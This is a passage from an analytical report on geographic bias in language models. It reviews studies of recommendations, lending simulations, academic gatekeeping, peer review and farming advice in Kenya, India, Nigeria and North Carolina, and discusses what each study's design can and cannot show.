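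A model that favours rich towns is not always biased, since some users, such as restaurant owners, need customers who can pay. A remote worker looking for low rent does not need rich neighbours. A fair test would state what the user needs, list the towns that meet those needs, and check whether the model still passes over the poorer ones. Results may also vary by city. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), which tested models on housing searches in four US cities, found that a city's geography could strengthen or weaken racial steering, the practice of directing home-seekers to different areas by race.

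An older study of brands comes closer to changing only the place. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) told four models that a user was buying gifts for two friends, one in a high-income country and one in a low-income country. The models had to suggest a luxury or non-luxury brand for each friend and could choose the same type for both. GPT-4o suggested luxury brands for 98.88% of the friends in high-income countries and 1.97% of those in low-income countries. The results for Llama 3 were almost the same.

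Since the user was paying, the friend's income was not an obvious reason to choose a cheaper gift. But the prompt mentioned a rich and a poor country together and offered exactly two kinds of brand, which may have encouraged the model to pair each country with one kind. Asking about one friend at a time would show how much of the gap came from that contrast.

The same study also shows that a different kind of prompt can reverse a model's preference. The models generally associated global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. But when a user named a home country and both brands cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time. The exception was electronics, where 98.44% of its recommendations were for global brands. Gemma, a Google model, preferred global brands overall. These models are now at least two years old, so the percentages are out of date,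 but it is still unsafe to generalise from a single kind of prompt.

### Places in the background, and places ignored

Many applications add the user's location to a prompt without the user typing it. Col and Chan found that the method of adding it can greatly affect how often a model mentions it. On open-ended requests unrelated to geography, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 16.0% of answers when the country appeared in a profile block, and in 3.8% when it appeared in the system instructions. Averaged across methods, all five models mentioned the location most often for users in Oceania, and least or second least often for users in Asia.

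A location field can change answers even when it names no real country, so swap experiments should compare two named countries in the same format. Col and Chan counted only explicit place names, so their figures do not show whether prices, tone or quality of advice also changed. They also tried to remove the effect by training two of the models on neutral answers, but this made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen slightly worse.

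A model can also fail by ignoring the place when it should matter. In April 2026, for *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had four models divide national social budgets for Spain and Germany, six times each. GPT-4o's two budgets were nearly the same throughout, with pensions at 7.9% in Spain and 8.0% in Germany. DeepSeek-V3's were also very similar. Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly adapted its budget to the country, giving pensions 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany, and health 22.4% in Spain and 25.7% in Germany.

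Besides the country's name, the prompts changed the budget and the problems described, including youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany. Claude's shift could therefore be a response to those descriptions. GPT-4o's lack of change is more striking because the prompts also differed in these details.

It is less clear that similar budgets were wrong. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared both countries with one approximate European pattern, in which pensions take 40% to 45% of social spending, so their benchmark cannot show how much the two budgets should have differed. The benchmark also exaggerates the shortfall in pensions, because the models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same total, while the European pattern covers only items such as pensions, health, family support and housing. But GPT-4o's 8% for pensions is so low that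 this difference in coverage is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

### Simulated decisions and real employers and lenders

A paired experiment can show that a place changes a model's output, but the mortgage study shows that this output can differ greatly from what lenders do. Lenders had denied every application in the sample, yet Llama-3.1-8B would have approved nearly half of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The models' reasons also matched the lenders' poorly, with average overlap between 0.21 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of US lending data in which lenders gave insufficient collateral as a reason less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. The models gave that reason more often for minority neighbourhoods.

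The experiments also do not show how many companies use a language model to make these decisions. Agarwal and colleagues report that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that figure includes tools for sorting documents, and most of those tools may not be language models. A real lender would have credit scores and perhaps a human reviewer, who could catch a biased recommendation or trust it too readily. If one lender rejects an applicant, another may still accept them, unless both use the same model.

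There is some evidence that models influence people's decisions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe a 2024 experiment in which participants divided a public budget before and after talking to a politically biased model, and moved towards the model's position. The result does not show that a loan officer would adopt a model's assessment of a neighbourhood, because the bias was political and the budget was hypothetical. A lender could test this by running paired applications through its own system, with complete files and its usual reviewers, and comparing the final decisions.

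## Experiments and audits in scientific research

The paired designs used to study loans and exchange places can also be used to study academic careers. A language model can affect a researcher's chances when they ask, as a student, where to apply, and later when they request a colleague's data or submit a paper for review.

### Where to study

In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues asked three small open-weight models to recommend three master's programmes to each of 360 invented students. The students differed in gender, economic class and nationality, and the basic prompt asked for universities likely to accept the student. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations went to the US and the UK, which together have about 19% of the universities in the ranking the researchers used as their catalogue.

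Llama-3.1-8B named universities in 58 countries, or 48% of the total, and Gemma-7B named universities in 17.4%. Shailya and colleagues describe Llama's share as less than half the globe, but the total works out to about 121 countries, roughly the number with at least one ranked university. Gemma's share would then be 21 countries.

To measure how well a model covers each country, they propose a Geographic Representation Score. Suppose a model names $k$ of a country's $n$ ranked universities, and the ranking lists $N$ = 1,503 worldwide. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

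$$\text{GRS} = \sqrt{\min\left(1, \frac{k/n}{n/N}\right) \times q}$$

where $q$ measures the standing of the recommended universities within their own country. It is 1 if every recommendation goes to the country's top-ranked university and 0 if every one goes to its lowest-ranked. The table gives Llama's results, with the counts worked out from the published shares.

| Country | Ranked universities | Named by Llama | $q$ | Score |
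|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 197 | 47 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| South Africa | 11 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| India | 46 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first part of the formula is meant to stop countries with many universities from dominating, but it is easy to satisfy. Any country with 38 or fewer ranked universities gets full marks once the model names one of them, while the US needs 26 to be named. The score also leaves out how often a model recommends each country, so a model can score high without spreading its recommendations evenly. The share of recommendations going to the US and the UK is better evidence of how evenly they are spread.

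Low scores also need careful interpretation. Llama named one Indian university, but the score is zero because that university was the lowest-ranked in the country. It named both Nigerian universities, but it named the lower-ranked one about 11 times as often.

Asking for universities "regionally accessible" from the student's home did not reliably raise countries' scores. Nigeria's rose in all three models, but South Africa's fell to zero in all three, and India's and Brazil's stayed at zero.

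The audit has no benchmark for where these students would be admitted or want to go, so it can't show how large the US and UK share should have been. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may name more universities. But a student who relied on Gemma would not have heard of any university in about 100 countries that have at least one in the ranking.

### Who gets the paper or the data

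Researchers whose libraries can't afford a journal often email authors for copies of their articles. In *Need or Reputation?*, a model plays a professor who receives two requests and can grant only one. One requester comes from one of 32 Global North countries and the other from one of 80 Global South countries, as classified by NORRAG, an education policy network. Both have the same academic status, from undergraduate to tenured professor, and ask for the same item (a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV).

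The researchers gave five models every pair of countries in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the Southern requester. The figures for each order are medians over the 12 combinations of resource and status, and those for both orders are means.

| Model | North listed first | South listed first | Both orders | Estimate at equal national income |
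|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 51.9 | 30.2 | 11–13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 11–13 |

The three large proprietary models favoured the South and the two small open-weight models favoured the North. The large models' choices contrast with the rating studies, in which models tended to rate the residents of poor countries lower. A model that rates a place low may therefore still favour it when allocating something.

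Across the five models, naming the Southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing the Southerner by 4.5. Llama chose the first-named person in 95% of the prompts that listed the North first, but in only 55% of those that listed the South first. These rates would have been equal if it had followed position alone. Gemma chose the Southerner in only 25% of the prompts that listed the South first. Both models therefore preferred the North as well as the first name on the list. A study that used only one order would have found that Llama either strongly preferred the North or chose almost evenly.

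Among the large models, national income explains most of the pattern. When the Southern country was ten times richer, the odds of choosing its requester were nine to ten times lower. For example, a model that chose a requester from a poor country 90% of the time would choose one from a country ten times richer about half the time against the same rival. The models chose requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison. NORRAG counts Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as part of the South, but GPT-4o chose their requesters only 24% to 31% of the time.

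The last column of the table shows the estimated results if both countries had the same income. Claude's preference disappears, Gemini's becomes weak, and GPT-4o leans towards the North. These estimates have wide margins of error (23% to 49% for GPT-4o) and come from a fitted curve, because few Southern countries are as rich as the Northern countries they were compared with. However, the models' actual choices are consistent with them. In the 6.3% of comparisons where the Southern country was richer, the three models chose its requester 38% to 44% of the time.

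Income had little effect on Gemma and Llama, which favoured the North even when incomes were equal. Gemma made one exception for Georgia, which it chose more often than almost any other Southern country. In 40% of those cases it cited the requester's closeness to the university, apparently because it confused the country with the US state.

The models' stated reasons fit this division. The large models' reasons were mostly about scarce resources and barriers to access, while the small models' reasons were mostly about strong academic traditions and existing networks. But the required format put the decision before the reason, so the reasons may be justifications after the fact.

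The large models' preference was strongest for articles and weakest for CVs, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4o and Claude when two tenured professors asked for a CV. Only the CV prompt stated a purpose for the request, which may explain part of the difference. In a second experiment, four people from the same country competed, differing only in seniority. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. These choices differed little between Northern and Southern countries, except that Llama favoured PhD candidates more when the four came from the South.

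*Need or Reputation?* treats need as a defensible basis for choosing between two otherwise identical requests. Such a choice is still a geographic bias, and national income is a crude measure of one person's need. A scientist at a well-funded institute in Nairobi may have better access to journals than an unemployed postdoctoral researcher in Lisbon.

### When every request was approved

The researchers first ran a pilot in which each model received one realistic email at a time, from someone in a Northern or a Southern country. Every model approved every request, which left no preferences to measure, so the researchers made the resource artificially scarce and switched to a forced choice.

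The pilot greatly narrows what the main result implies for real email. An author can send the same article to any number of people, so an assistant that answers messages one by one would have no reason to choose between Ethiopia and Portugal. As with forced choices between places, the experiment reveals an ordering that may never affect an ordinary user. That ordering is more relevant to scarce things, such as laboratory places or travel grants. But applications for these come with evidence of merit, and nobody has yet tested whether country would still matter when that evidence is available.

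Uniform approval in the pilot does not prove that the models treat countries equally. Sharing an article is an easy request to grant, and a test in which every request is approved can't detect a small disadvantage. If the request were for sensitive patient data and the models refused half the time, refusals could still vary by country. The pilot also recorded only approval, so it would miss a case where a model approved two requests but attached more conditions to one of them.

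The forced-choice prompt may have encouraged the models to think about need, because it told them to analyse both people and avoid arbitrary decisions. Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its responses, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory, but it made that kind of choice in nearly all the others. It refused more often when the Northern requester came first (5.7%) than when the Southern one did (1.0%).

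The experiment can't show whether safety training turned the large models towards the South, because the models also differ in size and original training data. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are large and had extensive later training, while Gemma and Llama are small and had less. Any of these differences could explain the split. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would isolate the later training, and comparing the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 would come closer to isolating size. The cause matters in practice because small models can run on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural candidates for private email assistants.

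People seem to behave more like the small models. *Need or Reputation?* adapts an email experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), who found that people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive paywalled articles than people with German names. An invented Pakistani PhD student who asked for datasets also got more replies when based at New York University than at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Those universities differ in both prestige and country, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, and most of the experiments on peer review have the same problem.

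### Changing the author's affiliation

In single-blind review, which is common in economics, reviewers know who wrote a paper and where the author works. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) first gave four models 1,220 papers, 120 of them written by AI, without author details. The models' ratings broadly followed the rank of the journals that had published the human-written papers, so the models can detect something about a paper's quality from its text.

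The researchers then attributed 330 of the papers to each of six universities in turn. The table shows how much each affiliation changed a model's rating compared with an anonymous version of the same paper, in points on a six-point scale from rejection to acceptance. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

| University | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
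|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | +0.22* | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.11* |
| Harvard | +0.24* | +0.08 | +0.12* | +0.18* |
| London School of Economics | +0.15* | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07* |
| Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Nanyang, Singapore | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07* |
| Chulalongkorn, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.02 |

The most consistent effect is a bonus for famous universities rather than a penalty for universities in poorer countries. GPT-4o mini's bonus for MIT is about three-quarters of the gap between papers from the top 25 journals in the sample and papers from the next 25. Cape Town's ratings did not differ significantly from the anonymous ones in any model. Only Chulalongkorn's ratings were clearly lower, and only with Claude and Gemma.

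Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a similar test with nine models and 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones. For papers that the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked affiliation a better score in 25.2% of comparisons, favored the lower-ranked one in 7.4%, and scored the two equally in the rest. Llama 3.1 70B gave both affiliations the same score in 97.2% of comparisons.

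Most of those ties disappeared when the researchers used each model's expected rating instead of its most probable one. By that measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. As with GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of places, the preference would rarely show in a single score, but it could matter if an editor used the probabilities to sort many submissions.

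Author affiliation sometimes changed whether a paper was accepted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate, then added author details to the anonymous papers. With Gemini, 17.5% of accepted papers became rejections when given a lower-ranked affiliation, compared with 10.3% when given a highly ranked one. Among rejected papers, 10.3% became acceptances with a lower-ranked affiliation and 16.7% with a highly ranked one. Since even a highly ranked affiliation led to some rejections, only the differences of six or seven percentage points can be attributed to the university's rank.

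### Rank and country

The eight highly ranked universities in that test are in the US, the UK, Switzerland, Germany and China, and none is in a poor country. Four of the lower-ranked ones are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and the other four are in the US, Germany and China. The researchers also matched the authors' names to the country, so moving a paper from MIT to Lagos could change the author from Liam Smith to Musa Adebayo. The change in university rank, country or name could have lowered the score.

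The same data could separate some of these effects. Comparing MIT with Savannah State University, or Tsinghua with Henan University, would vary rank within a country. Comparing the University of Rostock in Germany with the University of Lagos in Nigeria would come closer to isolating the effect of country, although their ranks may not match and their names still differ.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to isolate the effect of university rank. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away in the same state, and Stanford with a public university in California. GPT-4o-mini judged ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading science journal, as both editor and reviewer, with 40 invented author names. It gave 402,500 responses in total.

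A less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, which is at most one point on a 100-point scale. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers, up from 6.7%, but this difference was only just significant. Showing any author instead of none had a larger effect and cut rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points.

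These figures are more modest than the paper's first version suggested. The September 2025 abstract, which appears in Digital Scholarship's *Prestige over Merit* (2025), reported "a significantly higher risk of rejection" for authors at low-prestige institutions. The August 2026 version describes the effects on rejection as smaller and mostly fragile. However, all ten papers had passed review at a selective journal, and affiliation may matter more for borderline manuscripts.

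Howell and colleagues provide evidence of a small effect of rank within one country, but their design can't detect an effect of country. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say they did not examine the location of an author's institution as a separate factor. The closest evidence on country is an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025). Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as showing that a model's evaluation can shift with the author's perceived nationality.

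One of Gemini's reviews listed a University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern that "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". In the gatekeeping experiment, the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured requesters from low-income countries. Assuming that Nigerian researchers lack resources could therefore help them when they request a paper but hurt them when they submit one. Some reviews instead gave authors at lesser-known institutions the benefit of the doubt, so the reviews would have to be counted to establish how common each response is.

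A comparison of equally obscure universities across countries should keep the author's name the same and include borderline papers. Adding famous universities could show whether a university's low rank hurts an author in Nigeria more than an author in Germany.

### Models in real peer review

Reviewers already use language models widely, at least in machine learning. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI-generated text, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 in full, people wrote 43% without AI, and the rest were mixtures. Such detection makes mistakes. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned the use of language models to write reviews in 2026, while ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use.

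Some organisers supply the tools themselves. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews, ICLR 2025 gave some reviewers automated feedback on their drafts, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. *TMLR*, a machine learning journal, has used language models to look for flaws in submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes both examples. Most of the evidence concerns computer science conferences, so it doesn't show how often journals in economics or medicine use such tools.

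Kim and colleagues also measured real acceptances at ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submissions. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%.

That result concerns the rules more than the models, because some reviewers in both groups used models. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one forbidden use. Neither rule allowed models to judge papers, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they did.

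Observational data suggest that AI assistance could affect peer review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. At ICLR, reviews with signs of AI assistance scored papers written without AI about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the summary reviews that guide the final decision were also more likely to recommend acceptance if they showed signs of AI assistance. However, reviewers chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them could explain part of these results.

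Neither study's main findings compare authors from different countries. An overall effect near zero could hide gains for authors in one country and losses for those in another. No one appears to have measured how AI-assisted review affects acceptances by country.

The affiliation experiments apply less directly to these conferences than to single-blind journals, because the conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers. However, removing names may not be enough to hide those identities from a model. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, probably because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising them.

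## Expert review and field use of farming advice

Good farming advice depends on location. Planting dates depend on the local rains, fertiliser on the soil and crop variety, and sprays on the local pests and which chemicals the government allows. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) drew on expert reviews of chatbot answers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Basic principles, such as the ratio of nutrients a crop needs, carried over between countries, but advice on rice pests did not, because the Indian state of Bihar and western Kenya have different pests and pesticide rules.

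The right answer can also differ between neighbouring farms. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* that it depends on what the farmer grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser is already in the soil, and what the farmer can find and afford.

Language adds another source of error. Many farmers speak their questions, and software then transcribes them, translates them into English and passes them to the model. Translation systems have confused some spellings of *dhaan*, a Hindi word for rice, with a word for money, and a question about mushrooms became one about mosquitoes. In such cases the model receives the wrong question, even if it could have answered the original correctly for the region.

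### Weeds in a Nigerian cassava field

The best-known early test is *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, which Tzachor, Devare and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2023. Extension services bring research-based advice to farmers, usually through local advisers. The team included researchers from Nigeria, Kenya and Colombia. They asked ChatGPT farming questions, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and looked for faults in the answers. The chatbot gave ambiguous advice about using pesticides against the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize. The team also asked how to grow cassava, a starchy root crop, in Nigeria.

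Suppose a Nigerian farmer asks how to control weeds in a young cassava field. A useful answer includes a herbicide that local shops sell, a dose, and the stage of growth at which to spray. The stage matters because some herbicides work in the soil before weeds come up, so spraying them too late wastes money and leaves the weeds alive. Others kill most of the green leaves they touch, and spraying them over young cassava can kill the crop.

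According to a press release from Reichman University, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), ChatGPT got the timing of the herbicide wrong. But three of the researchers, Koo, Devare and King, give a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, calling the cassava answers "not technically inaccurate". They object that some answers left out what to do at particular growth stages, and others recommended materials that smallholders might not be able to afford.

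The two accounts may refer to different answers, or to one answer that failed to say when to spray. A farmer who gets no advice on timing has reason to ask someone else, but one who follows wrong advice could lose a crop. Neither account gives the number of questions or an error rate. The researchers judged the answers but did not measure harvests, and a food crisis would require very many farmers to follow the same bad advice.

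Experts have rated newer models more highly. Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists in Kenya and India to write 114 questions in English, put them to several models, and had agronomists rate the answers for correctness, relevance and other qualities. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between the models. However, the team found it hard to write challenging questions that had a single correct answer whatever the farmer's circumstances. A high rating on a general question does not show that a model can adjust its advice to a particular field.

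### Wrong region, too general or too expensive

Advice can fail a farmer in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for another region | Planting dates that suit a different rainy season | Local records and the location of the field |
| Advice too general to use | "Use fertiliser as needed" | Doses, dates and product names |
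| Correct but unaffordable advice | An effective spray that costs more than the farmer has | Cheaper methods, credit or subsidies |

A reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true will catch the wrong planting dates but may approve the other two answers. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies fall armyworm from a photograph but recommends a chemical she can't afford. A model that knew more about pests would not solve her problem. In tests of FarmerChat, a farming chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, reviewers now also ask whether the advice suits a smallholder's budget and local supplies, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*.

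The clearest reported loss had another cause, a weedkiller meant for a different crop. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in sesame. The app's recommendations included fomesafen, a weedkiller for soybean fields. Wu sprayed his field, and by the next day 150 mu (10 hectares) of seedlings were dying, according to *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Wu had used the app for more than a year and had gradually stopped doubting it. He had never noticed the warning, in small type above the conversation, that answers might be wrong.

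Another Chinese outlet, 百姓关注, identified the app as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026). The case shows that a chatbot's farming advice can cause serious harm, but it isn't evidence of geographic bias. The app recommended a chemical for the wrong crop, and the same spray would have threatened sesame in any country.

### Generic and specific advice in Bihar

Singh and colleagues at Digital Green tested whether training on local expertise makes a model's advice more specific. Agronomists corrected chatbot answers to 11,966 questions from farmers, and the researchers broke the corrected answers into 110,723 short facts about 60 crops in Bihar. One of these facts is that a farmer should apply 60 kg of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) several existing models on part of this material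 and tested them on 1,197 questions held back from training.

They scored each answer on recall, the share of the experts' facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision, the share of the model's facts that match the experts'. Unless otherwise stated, the training sets in the table combine expert-checked facts with machine-generated ones.

| Model and training | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
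|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no added training | 26.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, no added training | 13.4 | 94.2 |

An expert answer contained about nine facts on average. GPT-4o mini's answers included roughly two and a half of them without added training, and between four and five after training on the expert-checked examples. Llama 3 8B had by far the highest precision because its answers contained so little. They would pass a check for false statements while leaving out most of what the farmer needs.

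In a separate comparison, four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to the original in 203 of 308 cases. They had to choose one answer each time, so this margin may include cases where they saw little difference.

Singh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing dose or safety warning more dangerous than a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is reasonable for most advice, but less so for chemicals. Wu's plan failed because it included one product too many. The fine-tuned system also used a second model to reword the facts, and its answers to 200 pesticide questions contradicted the experts about three times, compared with about six for models that had not been fine-tuned. The difference is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that the system is safer.

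Specific advice can also mislead if its wording is ambiguous. The paper's own example of good advice is to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting, but elsewhere the paper gives 120 kg as the total for both doses. A farmer who applied that amount on each date would use twice the intended amount.

When extending such a system to new regions, it is cheaper to generate local facts by machine than to pay agronomists to check them, but the model recalled less after training on 62,000 mixed examples than it had with no added training. Recall recovered at 130,000 examples, but not to the level reached with 12,000 expert-checked ones. The work also needs repeating, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. All of these tests used English questions about farming in India, and none measured what happened in a field.

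### Retrieval for one region

Local knowledge can also be kept outside the model, in documents that a retrieval system searches for each question. In *AgriRegion*, Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) built such a system for the US state of North Carolina. They collected more than 70,000 documents, including the state's extension guides, scientific papers and textbooks, and divided them into over four million passages.

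Their abstract describes restricting the system to verified local extension sources, but the method gives nearby documents an advantage instead of excluding distant ones. It ranks passages by

$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha\,\frac{1}{1+d}$$

where $S$ measures how closely a passage matches the question in meaning, $d$ is the scaled distance between the user and the place the document covers, and $\alpha$ sets how much distance counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value given in the paper. A North Carolina guide with $S$ = 0.80 and $d$ = 0 scores 0.90. A study from far away with $S$ = 0.90 and $d$ = 1 scores 0.70, so the guide ranks first although the study matches the question better.

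Distance is only a rough guide to farming conditions. North Carolina's mountains are close to its coastal plain but have a shorter growing season. Advice from a distant region with similar soil and weather might be better than advice from a neighbouring one.

Fanuel and colleagues tested the system on 160 questions in 12 subfields, including soil, weeds, irrigation and farm economics. Its F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of four general models without retrieval. The gain was largest in irrigation (from 0.58 to 0.79) and smallest in economics and extension (0.07 each).

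F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The researchers present the gain as a 10–20% reduction in hallucinations (invented or false statements), but F1 does not count false statements. In one published example, both systems correctly gave 6.0 to 6.5 as the best soil pH for maize, and AgriRegion's answer differed mainly in mentioning North Carolina and explaining the reason. Another question is about what causes cold damage in stored cucumbers, which hardly depends on the region.

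The system's F1 score fell to 0.67 without retrieval and to 0.62 with randomly chosen documents, so relevant documents help. But these comparisons don't show that local documents help more than equally relevant ones from elsewhere. To test that, the researchers would need to run the same questions again with $\alpha$ set to zero, so that distance no longer counted.

North Carolina also has an unusually large supply of local guides. In the pilots that Collis and colleagues describe, teams in Kenya and Bihar had to find, check and update material from dozens of sources, sometimes more than 100. Most of the good, current material was only in English, and some of it left out important crops or practical advice for the region.

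### What farmers reported in Kenya and Bihar

Those pilots, called the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), ran from late 2023 to early 2025 with money from the Gates Foundation. Five groups built chatbots or telephone services that combined a language model with farming documents, weather forecasts and, in some cases, market prices.

The research company 60 Decibels then surveyed more than 800 farmers and asked how likely they were to recommend the service, from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. The pilots averaged about 60, while the company's benchmarks for other digital farming services were 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men.

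Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, since a farmer may not find out that advice was wrong until the harvest, if at all. Wu, for example, was satisfied for a year. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 30% holding a degree or similar qualification. Even so, a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so.

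The survey also shows why accurate advice may go unused. Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they couldn't get the supplies or lacked the money. The main reason farmers gave for not recommending a service was incomplete or irrelevant information. Better answers would address that problem, but farmers who lack supplies or money need credit, cheaper methods or better-stocked shops.

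### Is the advice less accurate in some regions?

As with official statistics, errors about Nigerian farming are evidence of a regional gap only if the same model does better elsewhere. None of the studies described so far makes that comparison. Tzachor and colleagues looked for errors in advice for Africa, Fanuel and colleagues tested models on North Carolina, and Singh and colleagues tested them on Bihar. Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists in two countries but discuss the two groups' ratings together. A regional gap is plausible, because models do much worse on Nigerian statistics than on British or American ones, but a model that does worse on a country's statistics may not also do worse on questions about its weeds.

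Comparing scores from different papers would be a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.70 in North Carolina, and GPT-4, a similar model, had one of 0.37 in Bihar. One score counts shared words in short answers and the other counts matching facts in long ones, so the difference is not evidence of a regional gap. This problem is common in the field. *Beyond the model*, a summary by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues of a November 2025 webinar at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes evaluations that use different data and criteria, which makes it hard to compare results between places.

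A fair test could use maize, which farmers grow in Kenya, Bihar and Iowa. Researchers would ask one model about the same problems in each place, such as choosing a variety, timing fertiliser and controlling a common pest. Local agronomists would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record wrong, vague and unaffordable advice separately. Some answers would need a second marker from outside the region, because stricter marking in Kenya could otherwise be mistaken for worse answers.

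### Trials that measure harvests and income

Many farmers use these tools, but that doesn't prove the tools help them. FarmerChat has answered more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, according to Singh and colleagues. In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers made almost daily use of a chatbot linked to field sensors, but that phase of the study lasted only 15 days, too short to measure a harvest. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) compares a model's advice on growing maize in the Indian state of Karnataka with standard local practice over ten years of weather data, but the yields come from a crop simulator.

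Randomised trials now under way should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial of FarmerChat in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) covers the same app. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is a study of a chatbot for maize farmers in northern Nigeria.

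| Country | Villages | Groups compared | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 | FarmerChat, a motivational video, both, or neither | March 2027 |
| Ethiopia | 317 | Extension workers trained on the app, the same plus encouragement to sign up farmers, or neither | January 2028 |
| Nigeria | 240 | A basic chatbot, or one that explains financial risk in three different set-ups | December 2027 |

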